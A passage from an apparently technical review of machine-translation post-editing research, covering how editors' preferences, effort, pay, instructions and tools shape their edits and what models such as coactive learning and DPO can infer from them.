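| C | paitsi jos pyydät meitä olemaan julkaisematta | except if you ask us not to publish |
| E | paitsi jos pyydätte meitä käyttämättä | except if you ask us without using |
| A | paitsi jos pyydätte ettemme käytä sitä | except if you ask that we not use it |
| D | paitsi jos kiellätte sen | except if you forbid it |
| B | paitsi jos erikseen kiellät sen | except if you specifically forbid it |

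Student C kept nearly all of the draft and added the missing verb, which produced correct but slightly unusual Finnish. E tried a similar edit, which was necessary, but deleted a word that the construction needs and left the sentence ungrammatical. B and D replaced "ask" with "forbid", which is more idiomatic, and B added "specifically", which has no equivalent in the English. B and C also changed the plural "you" to the singular, although the plural was acceptable.

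The draft had to change, but nothing in the source required "forbid" or "specifically". Necessary edits therefore reflect preferences too, and the percentages in the tables can't capture this because they classify each edited word by whether the draft was wrong. Someone who saw only B's version couldn't tell the correction from B's taste. Seeing all five versions makes it much easier to separate them.

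Editors often agree on whether to edit a passage. Koponen and colleagues divided the text into 165 short passages, and between 9 and 13 students saw the neural machine translation of each one. For 120 passages, all the students, or all but one, made the same decision about whether to edit. They were more evenly divided over the other 45.

### When the label depends on the job

Whether an edit is necessary depends partly on whether the client ordered light or full editing. The draft of the BBC text translated "output" as *tuotanto*, "production", in one sentence and as *julkaisu*, "publication", in another. When a student made the terms match, Koponen and Salmi's rules classed the edit as preferential, because each word was acceptable where it stood and the job was light editing. They note that consistency would matter more in full editing. Stasimioti and Sosoni's instructions for full editing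 told people to fix inconsistent terms, so the same change would have been required under them.

The pronoun "you" shows how much this can affect the totals. Finnish has a singular form and a plural form that can also be polite. The rule-based system always used the plural, the statistical system always used the singular, and the neural system used both. Each student's text combined passages from all three, so it switched forms partway through. Many students made the forms consistent, and the researchers counted every such change as preferential. Part of the 61 per cent for rule-based drafts therefore comes from the experiment's mixing of the three systems' output.

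Some edits change a correct sentence because its wording conflicts with another sentence. Both the draft and the post-edit are correct on their own, so the edit looks like a matter of taste unless the record includes the whole document and the instructions.

Edits that require other edits cause a similar problem. In Finnish, replacing one verb with another may require new endings on the nouns that go with it. If a different verb would have avoided these changes, Koponen and Salmi counted the new endings as preferential. One choice of verb can therefore add several words to the preferential total, even though the endings were compulsory once the editor had chosen that verb.

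Judges find necessity harder to assess than correctness. In the 2019 study, two researchers independently assessed most of the texts, using an agreed list of acceptable solutions. They agreed on whether an edit was correct in 95 per cent of cases and on whether it was necessary in 90 per cent. People can disagree much more when they have prepared less. In a check for *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark for language models, annotators looked at 30 machine-translated sentences that a native speaker had chosen to edit and judged that 16 had already been accurate.

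Editors who are allowed to improve the style will do so. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied professional corrections of Google's translations from English into Sinhala, in a project that allowed stylistic changes but didn't require them. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify 200 post-edits from each subject area. In literature, 49.5 per cent were purely stylistic, and in Wikipedia articles 48 per cent fell into the same subjective categories. In news, editors mostly fixed punctuation and spelling. Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary examples and agreed with one another well, though not perfectly. Each post-edit was classified as a whole, by its main category, so these percentages aren't comparable with the Finnish counts of single words.

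### Drafts written by a language model

All the counts so far concern dedicated translation systems. Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, provide a small count for a language model. Twenty students used ChatGPT-4.5 to translate a 127-word German news report on inflation into Spanish. They then had 45 minutes, with dictionaries allowed, to make the result accurate, fluent and suitable for a newspaper.

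The researchers recorded 132 instances. About half (50.8 per cent) involved an error by ChatGPT, which the student corrected, missed or replaced with another error. Another 28.0 per cent were preferential changes, and 21.2 per cent were new errors in wording that had been right. As in de Almeida's thesis, the total includes missed errors, so preferential changes made up more than 28 per cent of the actual edits.

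The percentages correspond to 37 harmless preferential changes and 28 harmful ones, so 43 per cent of these changes to sound text made it worse. For Koponen and Salmi's students, the figure was 36 out of 271, or 13 per cent. ChatGPT's fluent style may have had little to do with the higher rate. The students who edited its output had German closer to intermediate than to the level their course expected, and their text was full of economic terms. The Finnish students worked from English, and their text had no specialised vocabulary.

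All 132 instances come from 12 students. Mihalache and Varela Salinas explain that the other eight changed only what needed changing and did so correctly. But their scheme has a category for ChatGPT errors that students corrected, so the total should include those eight students' corrections. If it doesn't, the true share of preferential changes is below 28 per cent. The experiment shows that students make preferential edits to a language model's draft, as they do to other drafts, but it can't show whether they make more of them.

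## What makes editors change too little or too much?

The editors in these counts overlooked errors and rewrote correct sentences, sometimes in the same text. Carelessness and taste explain part of this, but so do the circumstances of the job: the wording and quality of the draft, the client's instructions, how the editor is paid, and the editing tool. For anyone learning preferences from edits, an editor changes too little when they leave wording they would have replaced if free to write as they liked, and too much when they make an edit only because the circumstances encouraged it.

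### The pull of the draft

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to drift towards a value the person has already seen. In post-editing, the anchor is the draft. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, tested this effect by comparing post-editing with unaided translation from the source text alone. They hired 16 translators for each of three languages (Arabic, French and German) and gave them 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator worked unaided on some of the sentences and corrected Google's drafts of the others. The translators were free to delete a draft and start again, but their post-edits were still significantly closer to the drafts than the unaided translations were, in all three languages.

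An edited translation can stay close to the machine draft without being worse for it. Most sentences have several good translations, and an editor who is given one has little reason to look for another. In this experiment the drafts seem to have helped. Online raters compared the translations in pairs and tended to rank the post-edits above translations written from scratch in every language, though the effect was weaker in German. The translators also worked faster with a draft. However, the raters were not experts, and they judged single sentences. A timer also submitted the translators' text after three minutes without typing, which may have been harder on those working without a draft.

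*Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) reviews several other comparisons that were less favourable to post-edits. In a 2009 study by Fiederer and O'Brien, people judging German translations of a software manual ranked post-edits higher for accuracy and unaided translations higher for style. Asked for a favourite, they chose the unaided version 63 per cent of the time. In a 2015 study of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada, 42 per cent preferred an unaided translation, 25 per cent a light post-edit and 24 per cent a full one. The unaided translation was therefore the most popular single text, although the two post-edits together drew 49 per cent.

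In a separate study of their own, Toral measured traces of the draft that remain after editing. One measure was the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so "the dog saw the cat" scores 4/5. In all six comparisons, unaided translations had the most varied vocabulary and drafts the least, with post-edits in between. For German subtitles, the drafts scored 10.9 per cent below the unaided translations and the post-edits 3.9 per cent below. Toral also trained simple language models on sequences of word classes (noun, verb, adjective and so on) in each language, and compared how well the source-language and target-language models predicted each translation. The post-edits followed the source language's typical word-class patterns more closely than the unaided translations did.

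Most of these comparisons have a flaw. The unaided subtitles came partly from volunteers, while professionals did the post-editing. In one news collection, the unaided translators worked from Czech originals and the machines from translations of those originals. Both collections also used light post-editing, in which editors were told to change little. The exception is a set of Chinese news articles, where professionals did both the unaided translation and full post-editing. This set showed the largest gap, with the vocabulary of the post-edits 4.8 per cent less varied than that of the unaided translations. Differences of this size are hard to see. Toral cites an experiment in which neither translation students nor a classifier could reliably tell post-edits from unaided translations.

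Giving people different drafts of the same text is a cleaner way to look for anchoring. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 translate a 594-word British newspaper editorial into French twice. One prompt asked only for a translation. The other asked for natural French with varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and no phrases copied from English patterns. Twelve master's students each received one of the two drafts at random and had 110 minutes for a full edit. On Toral's measure of vocabulary, the idiomatic draft scored 5.6 per cent higher than the plain one. After editing, the gap was still 5.5 per cent, so the students' vocabulary depended on which draft they received. Differences in sentence structure shrank and were no longer significant, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with six students in each group.

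### When the anchor makes the work worse

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied anchoring in grammatical analysis, where it is easier to tell which answer is right. For each word in a sentence, an annotator marks its word class, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. To save time, researchers often have a program called a parser do this first and then have people correct the result. Berzak and colleagues gave five trained students 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, and the remaining student judged the results. The students making corrections didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis.

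The researchers then scored both parsers against each corrected version. Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser's dependency and label both matched that version.

| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human-based key. Each scored about six or seven points higher against a key made by correcting its own output, because the students had left many of its answers unchanged. Each also scored two or three points higher against the key made from the other parser's output, because the two parsers tended to give some of the same answers. This anchoring occurred even though the students could not approve an answer just by skipping it and had to delete a mark from every line they accepted.

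It also lowered the quality. When a parser-based key differed from the human-based one, the judges preferred the human version in 57 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of answer. Most of the loss came from answers that a student had approved but the other parser disagreed with. For dependencies and their labels, the judges preferred the human version in about 80 per cent of these cases. Where both parsers gave the same answer, the figure was between 52 and 58 per cent, close to an even split.

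The human-based key had an anchor too, since the students who corrected another student's analysis left about 95 per cent of it unchanged. The experiment therefore compares a human anchor with a machine one, and people stayed close to both. Whether staying close to a draft helps probably depends on whether the draft is better than what the person would have produced alone. These students had spent months doing such analyses, so they had little to learn from a parser's draft. A translator working on an article about schizophrenia, one of the texts that Green and colleagues used, may be glad of a draft that supplies the terminology.

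For learning preferences, a good anchor is still a problem. A draft can improve the final text and at the same time reduce the number of choices in it that are the editor's own. (What happens when a model trains on anchored text is the subject of a later section.)

### Poor drafts and fluent drafts

If editors corrected exactly what was wrong, a worse draft would need more edits but end up as good as any other. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016), in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, tested this with nine English–Spanish systems that differed only in the amount of training text. The largest training set had 14.7 million sentence pairs, and each of the others was half the size of the one before, down to 57,000. Nine professional translators corrected news articles that mixed output from all nine systems, and were told to match the quality of a human translation.

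Better drafts saved time. The researchers graded the systems with BLEU, an automatic score based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Each additional BLEU point was associated with a saving of about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3 to 4 per cent. HTER rose from 0.41 for the best system to 0.50 for the worst.

The extra editing did not bring the worst drafts up to standard. After editing, 24 per cent of the worst system's sentences failed a quality check, compared with 11 per cent of the best system's. The sixth-best system had the fewest failures (7 per cent), and the only significant difference between any two systems was between it and the worst. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn conclude that worse drafts lead to worse final translations, but their data support this only for the worst system. Editors changed that system's drafts the most and still left the most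 errors in them, so a high HTER does not prove that the editor changed enough.

The translators differed from one another more than the systems did, with HTER scores from 0.34 to 0.54. Draft quality predicts editing effort even less well when the target language also varies. *DivEMT* (2022), which compared post-editing from English into several languages, reports that automatic quality scores correlated poorly with editing effort. Drafts in languages less closely related to English, or with more complex word forms, needed more edits on average. ISO's revised standard will add a clause and an annex to help project managers decide whether post-editing suits a text, according to ATC, a British association of translation companies.

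Fluent drafts cause the opposite difficulty, because they give the editor fewer reasons to stop. In Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment, two experienced translators had marked 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the idiomatic one. These are the averages for each student, combining the two translators' assessments of the post-edits:

| | Plain draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
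| Edits made | 36 | 21 |
| Errors corrected successfully | 30.6% | 15.2% |
| Errors missed | 49.2% | 70.8% |

The second row excludes missed errors, which the published edit totals include. By this count, the students with the idiomatic draft made about 40 per cent fewer edits than the others. Their draft contained fewer errors, which justifies some of the difference, but they still missed more errors, an average of 17 each compared with 15 for the other students.

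One sentence in the editorial mentions a war "that has horrified European populations". The plain draft translated this literally as *populations européennes*. The idiomatic draft had *opinions publiques*, which sounds more natural but drops the word "European". Three of the six students did not restore it. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that editors look harder at a sentence when a phrase is stiff and literal, and are more trusting when it sounds natural. They also consider whether a draft with less to fix is more monotonous to check.

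Differences between the errors in the two drafts could also explain the result. The annotators sometimes found the errors in the idiomatic draft more serious, but if its remaining errors were mostly subtle changes of meaning, students might have missed them in any style. A better test would plant the same errors in both drafts. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only six students in each group and one text. But if the result holds for other editors, then an editor leaving a passage unchanged becomes weaker evidence that the passage is good as language models write more fluently.

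### What clients ask for

Some editors change little because the client told them to. In their comparison of post-editing guidelines, Hu and Cadwell describe those that TAUS, an industry association, published in 2010 as the first public attempt at guidelines for the industry. TAUS tells editors to use as much of the draft as possible and to make the result comprehensible, readable or indistinguishable from human translation, depending on the job. ISO makes both demands too in its 2017 standard. *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines* counts eight requirements for full post-editing in that standard, meant to produce a text indistinguishable from a human translation.

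These two demands conflict. Green and colleagues found that human translators who start from the source text write something less like the machine draft than editors do. An editor who keeps as much of the machine wording as possible will therefore not produce quite what a human translator would have written.

Editors also receive the same instruction when they correct drafts for training data. *LangMark* (2025), a collection for training and testing programs that correct translations automatically, contains 206,983 short English marketing texts, each with a machine translation (MT) and a professional's correction, in seven languages. The instructions tell editors to decide quickly which parts of the draft are usable, and to make changes "using as much of the MT output as possible". The result should still have the right tone and read as if someone had written it in the target language. Editors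 also have to follow the client's style guides, glossaries and lists of terms to leave untranslated. An editor may therefore have kept a phrase because the instructions favour reusing the draft, or changed it because of a glossary, rather than out of personal preference.

The sample instructions in O'Brien (2009) go further. Editors should avoid purely stylistic changes and, when two corrections are equally good, choose the one that needs fewer edits. If they can't think of an improvement straight away, they should "leave it unchanged". This amounts to an order to satisfice, yet the sample calls the job full post-editing, which for TAUS includes stylistic changes. A later chapter, O'Brien (2022), notes that the levels are hard to define because organisations can differ on what counts as an "essential" fix. The label "full post-editing" therefore doesn't show whether a dataset's editors were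 allowed to improve the style.

Do Carmo and Moorkens (2020), in *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, discuss the distinction between satisficers, who accept a good enough choice, and optimisers, who look for the best one. They describe pressure on editors not to over-correct, and ask whether the industry is selecting translators who are happy to pick the least bad option. If it is, the edits in a company's archive come from people who are unusually tolerant of the machine's wording. Do Carmo and Moorkens add that a different translator often revises a post-edit before delivery. If the archive stores only the delivered version, both people's changes will appear to be one editor's work.

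Training may have a similar effect to instructions. In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, the two translators with an industry certificate in post-editing had the lowest HTER scores, 0.34 and 0.37, and were among the three whose sentences failed the quality check most often. This pattern fits the idea that the courses teach restraint, but two people are far too few to judge a certificate by, and the differences in quality between translators weren't significant.

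### How pay changes the incentive to edit

There seems to be no experiment that gave editors the same drafts and varied only how they were paid. Whether each payment method leads editors to change more or less has to be inferred from the incentives.

Editors are often paid by the word, which rewards speed. An editor who receives €0.05 per source word earns €1 for a 20-word sentence, however much they change. At 40 seconds per sentence, they earn €90 an hour. If they spend another 20 seconds per sentence improving the style, they earn €60. Every optional edit or careful check lowers their hourly pay, so payment by the word encourages too little editing.

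Lower pay per word increases the pressure on editors to work fast. Do Carmo and Moorkens cite an estimate that post-editing pays on average 60 to 65 per cent of the full translation rate per word, so a translator has to work about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast to earn the same per hour. In its guide *How to work with light post-editing*, the translation company Semantix says that it pays by the word and estimates a pace about twice that of ordinary translation. It also tells editors to ignore style and consistency of terms, so both the pay and the instructions encourage them to change less.

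Editors paid by the hour don't lose income by changing phrases they dislike, so more of their preferences should appear in the text, along with more changes that hardly matter to them. A client can counter this by limiting hours or comparing editors' speeds, which makes the incentives resemble those of payment by the word.

With payment by edit distance, the client compares the draft with the post-edit and pays more where more has changed. If each changed word earns ten cents, an editor of the appliance manual from earlier earns ten cents for replacing "switch" with "turn", which takes almost no thought, but nothing for spending half a minute checking a difficult sentence against the German and finding it correct. This method rewards quick, visible changes, so it is the most likely to produce unnecessary edits. It also discourages the checking that finds errors of meaning, so an editor paid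 this way could change too much and still miss more of those errors.

Professional pride and the wish to keep a client work against all of these incentives, and the size of the incentives is unknown. Much of the evidence comes from people on fixed fees. Green and colleagues, for example, advertised a fixed price of 8.5 US cents per source word, so their translators didn't earn more for extra improvements either. *LangMark* describes its pay as fair and in line with market rates but doesn't give the unit of payment, so its users can't tell which of these incentives applied.

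### Highlights that direct attention

An editing tool can also affect what people change, for example by highlighting words that may be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights with 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Each language group was split into four sets of three people. The first set saw no highlights, and the second saw highlights on words that at least two of three earlier editors had changed. The third set's highlights came from a program trained on human error annotations, and the fourth set's came from the translation model's uncertainty about its own words.

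The effect of highlights depended on the language. The Italian group changed 5 per cent of the text without highlights and 12 to 16 per cent with them. The Dutch group changed 14 per cent without highlights and 9 to 11 per cent with them.

An edit on a highlighted word has two possible causes. The highlight may have found a real problem, or it may have prompted an edit that the translator would not otherwise have made. To separate the two, Sarti and colleagues took the translators who had seen no highlights and checked how often they had edited the same words anyway. They published the editing rate for highlighted text and its ratio to the rate for the rest, from which the last two columns here follow:

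| Language and source of highlights | Highlighted words: not shown (%) | Highlighted words: shown (%) | Other words: not shown (%) | Other words: shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, earlier editors | 18 | 37 | 3 | 8 |
| Italian, trained program | 14 | 28 | 4 | 14 |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 11 | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| Dutch, earlier editors | 28 | 26 | 11 | 6 |
| Dutch, trained program | 28 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
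| Dutch, model uncertainty | 22 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In Italian, showing the highlights roughly doubled the editing of highlighted words, but editing of the other words rose at least as steeply. The highlights seem to have made translators more suspicious of the whole draft. In Dutch, translators edited the highlighted words about as often as before but the other words much less, as if they assumed that words without a highlight were correct.

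Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may be involved. But each condition had only three translators per language, and editors differ widely. Part of the contrast could be because the three Italian translators who worked without highlights happened to edit unusually little.

The extra attention helped translators correct serious errors. Before the main task, the researchers planted 13 of these, such as a reversed statement or a wrong number, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of them. Highlights did not improve ratings of whole segments as clearly, and they did not consistently make people faster. Most translators said that the highlights hadn't influenced their edits. The figures make that hard to believe, which is a reason not to rely on editors' own accounts of why they changed something.

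### Tools that make editing slower

A tool can also change how much effort each edit takes. In *Comparing Post-editing based on Four Editing Actions against Translating with an Auto-Complete*, Do Carmo (2020) had 50 translators correct technical and marketing texts in two ways. In the auto-complete mode, they typed their translation while the program suggested how to finish each word. In the other, they had to select a word and choose from a menu whether to delete, replace or move it, or insert something.

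Each edit took 16 seconds on average with the menu and 10 in the auto-complete mode. With the menu, translators made fewer edits per segment (2.85, compared with 3.21 without it) and returned to finished segments less often. Many found the menu intrusive, but they also said it made them plan their changes and concentrate on the important ones.

That could mean the menu discouraged hasty edits, or that it made small improvements too much trouble. Do Carmo did not assess translation quality, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The article also gives conflicting figures for the share of words changed. Its table lists 26 per cent for auto-complete and 24 per cent for the menu, but its text reverses them. Fewer edits therefore need not mean that less of the text changed. Familiarity matters too, since some participants already used auto-complete and none had seen the menu before. When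 they used the menu a second time, on a text they had just edited in the other mode, the time per edit fell from 19 seconds to 12.

The default on the screen may matter as much as the effort of typing. Green and colleagues put the draft in the box where the translator types, so doing nothing meant accepting it. Several of their translators moved the draft elsewhere and used only parts of it. Green and colleagues recommend keeping the draft available for reference without letting it interfere with typing. Editors would then have to choose each phrase they take from the machine, but anchoring would probably persist, as it did when Berzak's students had to approve every line.

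### Hidden preferences and manufactured edits

Anchoring, fluent wording, instructions to keep the draft and payment by the word mainly hide editors' preferences, by leading them to leave phrases they would not have written. Tools that make each change slow probably do the same. Payment by edit distance is the most likely to cause extra edits, because it pays editors for changes they may not care about. Glossaries and style guides also add edits. Payment by the hour should hide the fewest preferences but allow more needless changes.

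Highlights can lead editors to make more changes or fewer, as the Italian and Dutch translators showed. Very poor drafts produce many edits, but most are probably repairs that any competent editor would make. An editor busy with repairs may have little time left for changes that would reveal a personal preference.

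## Can preference be separated from effort in a model of the editor?

Deadlines, pay and tools can change what an editor does without changing what the editor likes. A simple model separates preference from effort by giving every possible text a value $V$, for how much the editor likes it, and an effort $E$, for the work of getting there from the draft. The editor chooses the text with the highest net score, $V - \lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is the value that one unit of work must add before the editor will do it. $\lambda$ is higher under a tight deadline than when the editor has time to spare.

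Here is an invented draft with two possible corrections:

| Text | Value | Effort | Net score, λ = 0.25 | Net score, λ = 1 | Net score, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light fix | 2 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Rewrite | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −7 |

At $\lambda = 0.25$ the editor rewrites the text, at $\lambda = 1$ they make the light fix, and at $\lambda = 5$ they leave the draft alone. The editor likes the rewrite best in all three cases, because the values never change. They switch from the rewrite to the light fix at $\lambda = 2/3$, and from the light fix to no edit at $\lambda = 4$.

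### One edit, two explanations

Suppose a developer sees only the light fix. It could come from the editor with $\lambda = 1$, who would rather have had the rewrite. It could also come from an editor who doesn't mind work at all ($\lambda = 0$), values the three texts at 0, 1.5 and 1, and so likes the light fix best. The two editors have identical net scores, so they would always make the same choice among these texts, and more edits of the same kind wouldn't tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit more than one combination of preference and effort.

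The edit still narrows the possibilities. Because the editor chose the light fix over the draft, the fix must add at least $0.5\lambda$ in value. Because the editor also chose it over the rewrite, the rewrite would have added at most another $1.5\lambda$. An edit pair therefore shows that the editor values the light fix at least as much as the draft, whatever weight $\lambda$ the editor puts on effort. It shows that the editor likes the light fix best only if $\lambda$ is zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the rewrite could be up to 1.5 points better than the light fix.

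Unedited drafts are even less informative. If $\lambda = 5$, we can infer from an unedited draft only that the light fix is at most 2.5 points better than the draft and the rewrite at most 10 points better.

A known change in effort would separate the two quantities. Suppose a tool offers the rewrite ready-made, so that it takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 2. If the editor's choices vary a little from day to day, their frequencies show how the net scores compare. The rewrite's score would rise from 1 to 2.5. Dividing that rise by the 1.5 units of effort saved gives a weight on effort of $\lambda = 1$, so the rewrite's value must be 3. A tighter deadline is less useful because it changes $\lambda$ by an unknown amount. The frequencies then show how much $\lambda$ rose but not its starting value, unless $\lambda$ was close to zero in one of the two conditions.

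This calculation needs a good measure of $E$, one that includes the mental work HTER misses. The model also assumes that the editor has all three texts in mind. Someone who overlooks an error never weighs the correction against the effort of making it, but the result looks like the choice of an editor with a high $\lambda$.

### Asking only for an improvement

One response to the problem is to leave effort out and expect less of the edit. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, described systems that present a result and receive a somewhat better one from the user. One of their examples is a machine translator that observes some of the corrections a user makes to a translated wiki page. They don't assume that the corrected text is the best possible, only that it closes part of the gap. With $y$ for the draft, $y'$ for the post-edit and $y^*$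 for the best text, the condition is

$$V(y') - V(y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[V(y^*) - V(y)\big] - s$$

The fraction $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The slack $s$ is zero or more and allows for edits that gain less than that fraction of the available points or make the text worse. In the invented example, the light fix gains 2 of the 3 available points, so it meets the condition with $\alpha = 2/3$ and no slack.

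The learner describes each text by a list of numerical features $\phi$, such as its length or formality, and estimates a weight for each. It presents the text that scores highest under its current weights $\theta$. After each edit it adds the difference between the two texts to the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \phi(y') - \phi(y)$$

If editors remove adverbs, for example, the weight on adverbs falls. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after $T$ rounds the average gap between the best text and the draft is at most

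$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the editor's true weights and $R$ limits the size of the features. The second term shrinks as edits accumulate. Halving $\alpha$ doubles it, so an editor who closes half as much of the gap must supply four times as many edits for the same guarantee. The learner needs to know neither $\alpha$ nor the slack.

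The proof still depends on the editor's effort. The learner always presents the text it currently rates highest, so a correction never reinforces its existing weights, and this keeps them from growing faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Each edit also brings the weights closer to the editor's true ones by exactly the value that the edit added. The total value added can therefore grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per edit falls towards zero. If every edit closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the draft and the editor's ideal text, that gap must be shrinking too, but the value added also falls to zero when editors give up.

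The slack term covers that case. An editor with $\lambda = 5$ makes no edits to a draft that is 3 points below the best text, so each round needs a slack of $3\alpha$. The first term then stays at 3, the whole gap, however many rounds follow. The learner can't improve either, because an unedited draft leaves its weights unchanged.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the assumption on web searches. Sixteen students used Google to answer ten questions, and the researchers built an improved ranking by moving every result a student clicked to the top. Based on relevance judgements from five assessors, the new ranking was better in about 60 per cent of cases and worse in about 10 per cent. Most of the rest were ties in which the clicks had not changed the ranking. The clicks remained reliable for students who unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order. This is good evidence that people's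 behaviour can reveal improvements, but a click takes almost no work, so the study provides little evidence about edits that take a minute each.

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. They updated the model with DPO and proved a similar guarantee for learners that don't rely on a fixed list of features. This guarantee has the same slack term, so it also weakens when an editor keeps leaving poor drafts alone.

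Other researchers bring effort back into the model as a stopping rule. In *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014), an expert improves a machine's solution, such as a delivery route, one small step at a time. The expert stops when no further step would add at least $\kappa$, the smallest gain worth the effort. If $\kappa$ were 1.5 and the invented editor made the light fix first (a gain of 2), they would not go on to the rewrite (a further gain of 1).

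This rule makes the amount of work informative. An expert who took four steps must have gained at least $4\kappa$, so one of the learning methods that Goetschalckx and colleagues tried multiplies each update by the number of steps. In simulations of route planning, this method usually reduced the expert's work fastest, though it did worst in a noise-free task with several travellers. However, the researchers chose $\kappa$ themselves and used the same value for every step. Their guarantee also limits the expert's work but not the remaining faults, and an expert with a very high $\kappa$ does no work however bad the route is.

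### Effort in robot corrections

Robotics research includes effort in the model of the person's choice. In an example from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. Older robots would give way and then return to their planned path. This robot treats the push as evidence about what the person wants and replans the rest of the movement.

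The robot's planned path plays the part of the draft, $y$. From the push, the robot works out the path the person seems to want, $y'$, by bending the plan smoothly around the point of contact. The probability of a correction is then

$$P(y' \mid y) \propto e^{V(y') - \lambda \lVert y' - y\rVert^2}$$

The value $V$ is again a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height and tilt. The effort is the squared distance between the two paths, so a correction twice as large counts as four times the effort. This is the value-minus-effort editor with some randomness added, so the person is more likely to choose a path with a higher net score.

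To turn this into a learning rule, the robot has to divide by a sum over every path the person could have chosen. Calculating that sum takes too long during a movement, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it using the original path alone. The effort term then no longer depends on the unknown weights and drops out. What remains is the coactive rule, with a number $\eta$ for the size of the step:

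$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\phi(y') - \phi(y)\big]$$

The robot therefore learns the same thing from a given correction whatever the value of $\lambda$, whereas in the exact model what it learns depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a learner has the right values for the invented draft and its two corrections, and then sees a light fix. The exact model counts this as evidence against the rewrite, in proportion to how likely a rewrite was. With no penalty on effort ($\lambda = 0$), the probability of a rewrite was 0.71, so its absence is strong evidence. The probability was 0.33 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.0006 at $\lambda = 5$, where the absence is almost no evidence at all. The approximation doesn't count the effort of a rewrite against it, but only because it ignores the rewrite altogether.

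In a user study, participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with one that returned to its plan. The researchers could not observe what each person wanted, so they chose the correct behaviour themselves, demonstrated it, and asked participants to obtain it with as little intervention as possible. The study shows that corrections can teach a robot a known target, but it doesn't test whether the robot could recover an unknown preference from people who are trying to limit their effort.

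Corrections can also change things the person meant to leave alone. Someone pushing the mug towards the table may tilt it by accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, address this by assuming that each push has one purpose. The robot finds the one feature that best explains the change and updates only that feature. Text has a similar problem when a new verb requires new endings on the nouns around it, as in the Finnish post-edits. But assuming one purpose suits a short push better than a whole post-edit, which usually contains several decisions.

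In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat each correction, demonstration or comparison as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of an option rises with its reward. Their model of corrections has no effort term. They count human time against a kind of feedback only when the robot is deciding which kind to request.

In this scheme, what an edit shows depends on the assumed set of options. If the editor chose between the draft and the light fix, the edit shows only that the light fix is better than the draft. If the editor chose among all possible texts, the edit is also evidence against the rewrite. DPO corresponds to the set of two, and SFT to the set of all texts, which Jeon and colleagues use for demonstrations. They warn that the assumed set may be wrong, since nobody observes it. Effort is one reason it might be, because a rewrite that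 takes a lot of work may never have been a serious option.

Their formula does allow for imperfect choices, through a number that sets how reliably people pick the better option. They show that it describes a satisficer whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. But this satisficer's errors are random, whereas the effort of editing biases every choice towards the draft. If the draft is worth 0 and the two alternatives are worth 2 and 3, someone choosing at random would leave the draft a third of the time, and any sensitivity to value makes that rarer. The model can't fit an editor who leaves half of such drafts unedited, so using it to infer values from that editor's choices would overestimate how good the drafts were.

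### A theory of learning from text edits

Misra and colleagues ask when edits justify the usual training methods. They write $q(y' \mid y)$ for the probability that a person who receives draft $y$ turns it into $y'$. Their first assumption is the condition on edits and their reverses from the first section. They call it the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid y)}{q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

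where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. (Every term also depends on the input $x$, omitted here.)

Their second assumption is that the editor has some minimum chance $\gamma$ of producing the best text $y^*$ in a single edit, whatever the draft:

$$q(y^* \mid y) \ge \gamma > 0$$

The case for DPO follows from the balance equation. A pair containing $y$ and $y'$ can enter the data in two ways. The starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ may write $y$, which the editor changes into $y'$, or it may write $y'$, which the editor changes into $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred text in the pair is the share of the first route:

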